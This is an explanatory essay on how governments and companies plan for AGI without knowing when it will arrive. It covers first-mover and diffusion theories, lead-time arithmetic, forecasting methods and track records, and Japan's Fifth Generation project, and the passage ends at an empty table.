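# How Great Powers and Companies Prepare for Dominant AI Without Knowing When It Will Arrive

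## Why AI is expected to decide power, and why its timing matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as translating a text or writing a program. Many governments and large companies now expect it to determine which countries and firms hold economic and military power. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and governments and companies in other countries now spend money and write laws based on a similar belief. None of them knows when the decisive systems will exist. Passing a law, building a power station or training a generation of engineers takes years, so they have to start before they know whether the need will come in two years or in thirty.

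Most of these plans concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use roughly that definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They wrote it for RAND, an American policy research organisation, using language models to draft most of the text and then checking it themselves. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) instead require AI to outperform at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The wording can greatly affect forecasts. When surveyors asked AI researchers about the full automation of labour instead of human-level machine intelligence, the median forecast was 69 years later.

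Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether the step from AGI to superintelligence would take days, years or decades.

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a forecast of when a stated capability will exist. A good one assigns probabilities to a range of dates instead of naming a single year. Even these probabilities are hard to defend, because AGI has never arrived before and no forecaster has a record of predicting it. Planners for AGI have nothing like an insurer's knowledge of roughly how many houses burn down each year. They face what decision theorists call deep uncertainty, in which experts can't agree on the probabilities or on the model that would yield them.

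### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that a forecast of "AGI by 2030" could refer to. A capability exists once some AI system has it, most likely inside the company that built it and possibly before anyone outside knows. Deployment comes when that capability is part of widely used products or working routines. Transformation begins when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the military balance. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

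Radio shows how long it can take for a new technology to go from first demonstration to full military use. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Ding and Dafoe trace its military development from Heinrich Hertz's demonstration of radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, and navies first used them in war in 1904, but in 1914 the Royal Navy still had only a "patchy global network". The American navy could have started adopting radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully into its operations, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

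AI may spread faster because a company can distribute software over the internet almost at once. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But the number of users doesn't measure how far factories or armies have reorganised to use AI.

The date that matters depends on what a planner wants to prevent. An AI model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. Retraining for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement, but not indefinitely, because benefit systems and training places take years of legislative and administrative work, as Sarma and colleagues note.

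### The first-mover account

On one account, AI could bring dominance to whoever develops it first. This would be a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain for the first to reach a technology. In most industries, rivals eventually erase that advantage by copying the leader. AI could be different if it speeds up research, including research on AI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human research effort, which is less than 5% a year worldwide, with the much faster growth of the inputs to AI. The compute, or processing power, used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. Together, these trends increase effective training compute more than tenfold a year. Improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools,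 perhaps triple that, bringing the total annual increase to more than thirtyfold.

Some of these figures are uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the growth of training compute from 2022 to 2024 is 1.5 to 11.8 times a year, and the last factor of three is an informal estimate by Anthropic, another AI developer.

From these trends, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humans'. This makes little difference while AI contributes a small share of the world's research. But once its share rivals that of humans, total research effort starts to grow at roughly AI's rate, and they think a century of technological progress could then happen in less than ten years.

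MacAskill and Moorhouse are writing about how to survive a decade of progress at ten times the usual pace, rather than how to win it, but at that pace a rival six months behind the leader would lack what once took five years to achieve. If the leader's AI also improves the leader's next AI, the gap may widen. People would not speed up along with the machines, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours at that pace.

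There are early signs of the loop. In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Helping to build a model falls short of running the research, though, and some researchers expect shortages of hardware, data or new ideas to hold back progress however much AI contributes. If they are right, superintelligence could arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates research. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They expect mathematics and computer science to accelerate more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments.

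A tougher objection is that AGI would not deliver dominance even if it were built. The political scientist James Fearon makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Nuclear-armed states can destroy one another, and Fearon doubts that AGI would change this. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would need a plan that works the first time, without a realistic test, against an opponent that could use decoys, randomise its movements and disconnect its systems from networks. So even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

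This seems right, but nuclear deterrence protects only the few states that have nuclear weapons, and only from conquest. An AI leader could still dominate markets or coerce everybody else. Governments may also not believe the argument. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that stability rests on what decision-makers think a technology can do. A government that fears a rival is close to a disarming strike might attack first, even if such a strike is impossible.

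### The diffusion account

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy after its invention, decides which powers rise. He asks why some states were better than others at adopting new technologies at scale, rather than who introduced them. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, Wellisz (2024) contrasts this with the older theory that nations rise by dominating a few leading industries.

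The theory applies to general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers. They keep improving and come to be used almost everywhere, but their full benefits arrive only after much else has changed. A factory owner who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor, which required rebuilding the plant's whole power system. As Ding and Dafoe recount, industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity didn't have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

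Ding's historical cases follow the same pattern. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, yet the United States pulled ahead economically by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and its output per head peaked at around 85% of the American figure in the first half of the 1990s. But computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, and Japan never caught up. Ding most stresses training large numbers of ordinary engineers to use the technology well.

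The best evidence that this carries over to war is a comparison between Russia and Britain. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, and its military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than any other customer in the country, but it had no strong electrical industry to draw on. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had twenty-five telephones, and the Germans, who had access to detailed Russian marching orders, took 100,000 prisoners. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, a narrower technology that needed fewer specialists, which suggests that general backwardness doesn't explain its weakness in electricity. The comparison covers only one technology and two countries, and Ding and Dafoe warn against generalising too far from it.

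In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a published exchange with Ding, critics question how useful his theory is to people living through a technological revolution. Daniel Drezner objects that analysts can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, and that politicians won't plan around effects that arrive decades later. Ding answers that researchers can look for early signs in patent data, and that leaders can at least learn from his work what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would enlarge America's pool of AI engineers.

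Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might drive its own diffusion, a more damaging question that Ding's reply doesn't address. Unlike electricity, which could not redesign a factory, a sufficiently capable AI system might redesign the workplace where it is used, learn the job while doing it and remove the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. The evidence so far can't settle this. Sarma and colleagues cite Danish research that found minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024, but statistics on electricity would have shown much the same when it was as new.

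If the first-mover account is right, governments should plan around the date when a capability first exists, and months may matter. Under Ding's account, they should focus on when AI transforms the economy, which may be far off. They still shouldn't wait, because engineering schools take a long time to change an economy and, as Drezner points out, Ding's theory implies that a shift of power is under way decades before anyone sees it.

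### Lead time and the cost of being late

Lead time is the period between deciding on a measure and having it working. It sets a deadline for deciding how to prepare for AI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance that AGI exists is 15% by the end of 2028, 35% by the end of 2030 and 50% by the end of 2032. A government is considering a measure that has to work before AGI exists.

| Work begins | Lead time | Ready | Chance of being late |
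|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 2 years | End of 2028 | 15% |
| End of 2026 | 4 years | End of 2030 | 35% |
| End of 2028 | 4 years | End of 2032 | 50% |

If preparations take four years, starting at the end of 2026 leaves a 35% chance that AGI arrives before they are finished. Starting two years later raises that chance to 50%. A government that could halve the preparation time and start at once would face a 15% chance, so it may gain more from speeding up its own procedures than from a better forecast.

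Suppose the government waits, and 2028 ends without AGI. That rules out the 15% chance that AGI would arrive by then. Of the remaining 85 percentage points, 35 fall before the end of 2032, so the chance of being late is now 35 divided by 85, or about 41%. That is lower than 50% but still higher than the 35% the government could have had by starting in 2026.

Whether to start early also depends on how much damage being late would do. Waiting two years adds 15 percentage points to the risk of being late. If starting early costs an extra $1 billion, it is worth the money when being late would do more than about $6.7 billion of damage, since 15% of $6.7 billion is roughly $1 billion. Under deep uncertainty, though, another expert might think the delay adds only 5 points, which would raise the threshold to $20 billion, and nobody has the evidence to show that either expert is wrong.

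Preparing too early also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues point out that money spent on a speculative danger is not available for a present one. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford lawyers, or hamper people who use today's AI for defence. These losses are easy to miss because no one can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. The argument that it's better to be safe than sorry would, taken to its extreme, justify almost any expense.

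Early planners may also prepare for the wrong thing. In its first decades, the steam engine only pumped water out of mines. Ding and Dafoe mention a late-1940s survey in which the US Department of Commerce estimated that about 100 mainframe computers would meet the whole country's needs. A government that waits until 2028 will know more about what AI has become, and the calculation above leaves out the value of that knowledge.

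Some measures largely avoid the dilemma because they are worth taking whatever happens. Planners call these no-regret measures, and Sarma and colleagues would fund them first. One example is hiring people who can test AI systems and track what they can do. Those skills would be useful whether AGI came in 2030 or 2050, or by a technical route nobody is now pursuing. A strict safety rule that makes sense only if AGI is close depends on a guess about timing, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to state that openly and set terms for revisiting the rule.

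## How well AI progress has been forecast

A government that wants to weigh lead times against the arrival of AGI needs probabilities, which forecasters produce in several ways. Some survey AI researchers or pool volunteers' guesses on a website. Others extend a measured trend, estimate how much compute AGI would take, or write a detailed scenario. Their forecasts of AGI have no track record yet, but some of their predictions about smaller things, such as test scores and mathematical proofs, can already be checked. In the last few years AI has mostly advanced faster than they expected, whereas in earlier decades it advanced more slowly than many forecasters expected.

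### Surveys of researchers

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers similar questions four times since 2016. It asks when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence". The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone has adopted them. Most definitions of AGI are less demanding.

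| Answers collected | Date of a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

These dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the latest edition, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The date barely moved in the six years to 2022, then jumped twelve years between two consecutive editions. ChatGPT was launched between them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers surveyed in 2023 also gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2027, which a planner who looked only at the median would have missed.

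AI Impacts sent the latest questionnaire to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

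A bigger problem is that wording still had a large effect in this edition. The researchers put the full automation of every occupation at 2098, 56 years after their date for every task. The two dates should be close, because if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, few occupations would still need a person. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. It suggests that many respondents have no settled view on either question.

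The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and also questions superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports its latest results. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

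Because the 2050 median is conditional, someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), not 50%. The chance would reach 50% only for a date some years after 2050.

### Forecasting platforms

Anyone can predict events on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and revise their predictions at any time. The site scores forecasters on resolved questions and publishes a combined forecast that gives recent predictions more weight. The combined forecast therefore responds to news much faster than a survey, and it has a good record on short, well-specified questions.

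Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of AGI has moved a long way, and in both directions. In 2020 it was about 2070, according to Sarma and colleagues. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives it as mid-2030 on 5 February 2025. By early 2026 it had moved later, to about 2033, and in late July 2026 Metaculus's question list showed October 2032.

Metaculus can't resolve a question as vague as "when will AGI arrive?", so it sets specific tests. In one, judges try to expose the machine during a two-hour conversation in which they can send it text, images and audio. Others involve robotics. A separate question on "weakly general" AI, with easier tests, had a median of August 2028 in the July list. Sarma and colleagues think narrower targets like these make the dates on forecasting platforms earlier than those in surveys.

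Forecasters who score well on short-term questions may not predict AGI as well. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists debated the dangers of AI for months and still disagreed substantially. Real-money prediction markets have an additional problem with distant dates because they tie up bettors' money until the question resolves.

### Extending a trend

METR, an American research group that tests AI models, produced the trend that forecasters now use most. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, and then has a model attempt them. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes, which may be a few minutes for a one-hour task.

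In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the time horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The trend that forecasters rely on most has therefore reached the limit of what METR can reliably measure with those tasks.

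The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. METR's January data give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time.

The choice matters a good deal. If the horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, it would have to double about 3.4 times to reach 167 hours, a working month.

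| Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | January 2027 |
| 4.2 months | 14 months | May 2027 |
| 196 days | 22 months | January 2028 |

All three dates could be too late, because 16 hours was a lower bound. The dates are also for a model that fails half the time, and few employers would accept that failure rate on an unsupervised month-long project.

The slow rate has already underpredicted progress once. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it reported that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months and warned that the trend might be accelerating. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before, had a horizon of about an hour. At seven months per doubling, the best model of early February 2026 would have had a horizon of a little over three hours, but Opus 4.6 had one of about twelve. Surprisingly, Metaculus forecasters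 moved their AGI date later over roughly the same period, though robotics, which METR doesn't measure, may partly explain this.

Any extrapolation assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue. Extending the trend in METR's data therefore can't test the argument by Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and can't plan.

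### Estimating the compute required

Forecasters who use compute-based models estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, then project when a developer will be able to afford it. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), which uses estimates of the human brain's computing capacity as its main reference point. Cotra's median estimate was around 2050. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than she had assumed, and analysts who put newer data into similar models get central dates around 2030.

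A basic forecast of the number of years until AGI divides the logarithm of the ratio of required to available compute by the logarithm of compute's annual growth factor. The required compute is uncertain because estimates of the brain's capacity differ by several orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as it roughly has lately, raising the requirement a thousandfold delays AGI by only three years. If effective compute instead doubles every two years, the delay is twenty years.

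So the result depends heavily on how long today's spending can continue, and therefore on money and electricity as much as on brains. It also depends on the assumption that a machine with enough compute will be as capable as a person. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has demonstrated this, and that no outside team has systematically tried to reproduce the main models.

In a 2023 model, Tom Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI takes over a growing share of AI research. He found that, under a wide range of assumptions, AI might go from slightly speeding up research to being able to replace human researchers in only a few years. His result depends mostly on how quickly AI can take over research tasks, and there is little public data on that.

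### Writing a scenario

A scenario tells a story to show how one event might lead to another. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents automate coding and then AI research, and superintelligence follows. Eli Lifland, another member, explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group hadn't found a good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

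*Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post on Astral Codex Ten, explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's modal forecast, the single most likely year for AI to start improving itself explosively. His median, the year by which he thought this was as likely as not to have happened, moved to 2028 while the group was writing. Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a prediction, but a forecaster can consistently think 2027 is the most likely single year and still expect it to pass without the event.

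The group has revised its forecasts repeatedly since then. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Press coverage the next month, including HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), reported forecasts of the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

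The AI Futures Project then shortened its timelines slightly in its second-quarter update for 2026. Its November update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The group's forecast had moved from 2027 to the 2030s and back in nineteen months.

A METR report from inside Anthropic prompted the latest change, along with similar revisions by other forecasters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that much of the shift was overdue, since the AI companies had been describing their internal pace for months.

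The group deserves credit for publishing its revisions. But its forecast moved by several years and back again within a year and a half, so it is a poor basis for a measure with a four-year lead time.

### Forecasts against outcomes

Mathematics offers the clearest comparison. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, as VentureBeat reported, researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 22 years and to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or about 2050. By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts disagreed widely about the harder goal. One quarter gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

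In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in thezvi's *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which is one of those problems. He also said that Anthropic had shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This is one commentator's account, and the proof may not count as a problem solved by AI because a person shared the work. If the account holds up, the forecast researchers made in 2023 was more than two decades too late.

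Tests designed to be hard for AI have not stayed hard for long either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025 with 50 very hard problems, of which the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

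There are reasons to discount such scores a little. Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems before it issued the corrected set. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's original development and had access to most of the problems and solutions at the time. The contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced a record score. More generally, a model's training data may include test questions, or its developer may have tuned it for the test. But a rise from 5% to nearly 100% in fourteen months is too large for these factors alone to explain. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

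Earlier forecasters tended to err in the other direction. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that the experts' predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Forecasters tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to attract interest but far enough away that they may have retired by then. The collection is small, and many of its predictions were informal remarks about a poorly defined goal.

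In the recent surveys, the forecast number of years to go fell from 45 to 18 in eight years. It would have stayed about the same if researchers were only repeating that habit. But 18 years is back inside Armstrong and Sotala's range, so the next few surveys will be a better test of whether the habit persists than the last few.

### Which signals hold up

Sarma and colleagues rate the evidence by how consistent and independent each signal is. The ratings don't measure how accurately it predicts a date.

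| Signal | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | High | AI needs more than compute |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong together |
| Shift of forecasts to earlier dates | High | Definitions and participants vary |
| Performance continuing to rise predictably with compute and data | Medium | A change in methods could break the pattern |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record |
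| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | No agreement on how fast AI spreads |

The low rating for specific dates is hard to dispute, but the high ratings for investment and for the shift in forecasts seem generous. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies investing the most often make the boldest forecasts, and that a company may spend heavily only because it fears falling behind. The forecasts are also not fully independent. The AI Futures Project has used METR's time horizons to set the compute its model requires, and a single METR report led several forecasters to revise their estimates in November. If performance on METR's tasks overstates what AI can do in real work, many forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

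Sarma and colleagues also argue that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 matters little in practice compared with the much larger shift away from mid-century dates. That is probably true for long-term investments such as engineering schools. But if a government ordered a safeguard at the start of 2026 and it took two years to build, it would be ready in 2028, which is too late if AGI arrives in 2027 and two years early if it arrives in 2030.

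### Objections to forecasting AGI

Some researchers think AGI is the wrong thing to forecast, because there is no single threshold to cross. AI can write expert-level code and still fail at simple physical reasoning. According to HotNews.ro, Henry Papadatos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, told *The Guardian* that the term AGI made sense when AI systems could only play games such as chess and Go, but means less now that they are fairly general.

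An October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews gives this some support. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is small, but these specialists can try the same systems and still disagree about whether AGI already exists.

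If AGI is strictly defined as matching human experts at every task, the definition still works when AI's abilities are uneven, because AGI arrives only when AI has matched them at the last task. But the unevenness makes any estimate of the time left unreliable. An AI that beats people in 80% of fields could be nearly there or decades away, depending on what is in the other 20%. Planners can avoid some of this problem, and get forecasts they can check, by asking about particular abilities, such as carrying out a month-long software project alone.

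A second group of critics asks who gains from the forecasts. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) studied statements by leading figures in the AGI business and describes what he calls deep hype, which consists of promises to transform civilisation at some undefined future date. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but nobody can check these promises now, so investment and political attention keep flowing. He sees venture capital as the main force behind deep hype and argues that the hype helps private companies present democratic regulation as obsolete.

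Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip kept doubling, and chipmakers then planned around that rate because they expected competitors to match it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of early AGI may likewise bring AGI closer by attracting money and talent, or delay it by alarming governments into slowing it down. *AI 2027* reached the White House within weeks of publication, and Vice President JD Vance referred to it in an interview in May 2025.

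This is a good reason to discount forecasts by people with something to sell. These include the revenue forecasts that companies use to justify data centres, and OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted it might completely miss. But interested parties can still be right, and Belsunces Gonçalves's analysis of what people in the industry say can't show whether their dates are wrong. AI Impacts and METR have no AI models to sell, and their evidence has moved in the same direction. The claim that nobody can check the promises also applies much better to civilisational transformation than to a FrontierMath score. In Moore's example, the shared forecast also let chipmakers, investors and governments plan together.

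The third objection, related to Ding's diffusion account, is that AI may become very capable soon but change the economy slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Sarma and colleagues group it with the work of economists who expect factories, robots, regulation, workplace habits and public opposition to slow AI's economic effects, and who may put economic transformation in the 2040s or later. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, likewise told *The Guardian* that people were beginning to appreciate the enormous inertia of the real world.

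Experiments have shown that a capable tool doesn't always help its user. At Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work than those without it on tasks within its abilities, but did substantially worse on tasks outside them. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without AI, yet believed AI had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, so the trial is weak evidence of how much today's models help, but it still gives reason for caution about forecasts that rely on what users report.

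AI can progress very fast inside the companies that develop it even while its effects elsewhere are slow. A developer can use its own model for AI research as soon as the model works, without waiting for other industries to reorganise or for a regulator to approve a product. The companies' internal records of how much research AI now does would be the best evidence of how far this has gone, but the companies keep most of those records private.

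## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the replies to it, 1982–1993

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. The United States and Britain soon started their own programmes, partly because some of their politicians and researchers feared that Japan would take over the computer industry. All of these programmes ended decades ago, so their results can be compared with their schedules.

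### The Japanese plan

Until the late 1970s, the ministry's computer policy was to catch up with foreign firms. By 1979 Japanese computers were among the most advanced in the world, and the ministry wanted original technology that other countries would use. Its committee met more than a hundred times before settling on a plan in 1981, according to a Japanese summary reproduced for American readers in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993).

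The committee wanted machines that could reason from stored knowledge, and it chose logic programming to build them. In logic programming, a person writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them, whereas in ordinary programming the person writes out the steps for the computer to follow. For example, from the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother, the computer can conclude that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. Each application of a rule is called a logical inference.

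The committee also bet on parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. The finished prototype was to have about a thousand processors and perform between 100 million and 1 billion inferences per second. A typical workstation of the time performed about 100,000.

The ministry and Japanese computer companies set up a laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), to do the work in three stages.

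| Stage | Planned length | Actual length | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic technologies | 3 years | 3 years | ¥8 billion |
| Small and medium subsystems | 4 years | 4 years | ¥22 billion |
| Complete prototype | 3 years | 4 years | ¥25 billion |

These rounded figures come from Kahaner's report. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

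The ten-year plan left room for change. ICOT drew up the details of each stage at the end of the one before, and the budget depended on results, according to the project's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project*. The researchers used this freedom to change programming languages, though they kept to logic programming until the end. They had started with Prolog, an existing logic programming language, which tries one rule and goes back to try another if the first fails. This suited a single processor better than a thousand, so they designed a new language, KL1, in which a process commits to a rule once its conditions are met and doesn't go back. KL1 made parallel work practical but gave up some of the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive.

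### How the alarm spread

The best-known warning was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a book by the American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. It argued that Japan was about to take the lead in AI, a technology invented in the United States. Feigenbaum told a committee of the House of Representatives that reasoning machines were inevitable, and recommended the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, as one body that could respond. DARPA had long funded his research.

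*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how DARPA used alarm about Japan to seek money from Congress. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its funding before it was finished, so it is not an official defence of the agency. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, visited the project in Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind in AI and were following the wrong technical path. But Cooper needed funding, and Congress was worried about Japan. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said later. In April 1983 a senior congressional aide told him that his request for $50 million to start a programme was too small.

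Kahn had his own reasons for wanting the money. He thought budget cuts in the 1970s had left good American computer scientists short of funds, and that chips, computer design and AI software were all ready for rapid progress. The Reagan administration was also raising defence spending. Japan's project probably made the American programme larger and easier to win support for, but Kahn would have wanted something like it anyway.

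### The American and British programmes

DARPA published its plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative in October 1983. The agency proposed spending about $600 million in the first phase, starting at $50 million a year and rising to $150 million, with schedules that ran from 1984 to 1993. By the end of the initiative, DARPA had spent just over $1 billion, more than twice what the Japanese project cost.

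Kahn wanted to fund basic technology and see what it made possible, but Cooper wanted products with dates because he thought Congress and the armed services would not pay for anything vaguer. The published plan included one application for each service. The Army would get a vehicle that could drive itself 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scout a target and report back. The Air Force would get an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy would get a system to help commanders manage a battle.

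All three depended on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. The vehicle alone needed about 6,500 rules and a computer that could apply 7,000 rules per second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 per second.

Kahn asked specialists to predict where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough money, and DARPA then combined their predictions into one schedule. It looked like an engineering timetable, but DARPA had acknowledged in an earlier draft that success would depend on technological breakthroughs, which nobody can schedule. Roland and Shiman point out that, as a result, the people building the vehicle had to start designing it years before they knew what the vision software or the expert systems could do.

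In 1984, when the programme was already under way, computer scientists Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett told the Pentagon in a report that they doubted AI was ready for these uses. Brooks recommended backing powerful small computers instead, because the commercial market was already improving them quickly.

Several American companies responded as well, founding the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium for shared research, in January 1983. By 1985 it had 21 members and a research budget of nearly $70 million. Congress helped in 1984 by reducing the damages that such ventures could face under competition law.

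Britain's Department of Industry sent a delegation to Tokyo in October 1981, when the Japanese ministry presented its plans at an international conference. Britain then set up the Alvey Programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990 and funded research in information technology, including expert systems. Alvey was broader than either ICOT or Strategic Computing and did not aim to build one particular prototype.

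### What the programmes delivered

*Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) confirms that ICOT built its parallel machines and reached the lower end of its speed target. ICOT also wrote an operating system of about 133,000 lines in its own language, which refuted the view that logic programming was unsuitable for such work. But few people used the machines. Hervé Gallaire, another foreign evaluator, had hoped to see some of the technology in use by the end of the project, but in his *Report on FGCS Project* he found little in use and no direct effect on Japanese computer manufacturers. Bibel called the project an outstanding success as science but put its economic impact so far at "probably close to zero".

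Strategic Computing had more varied results, mostly as Roland and Shiman report them.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
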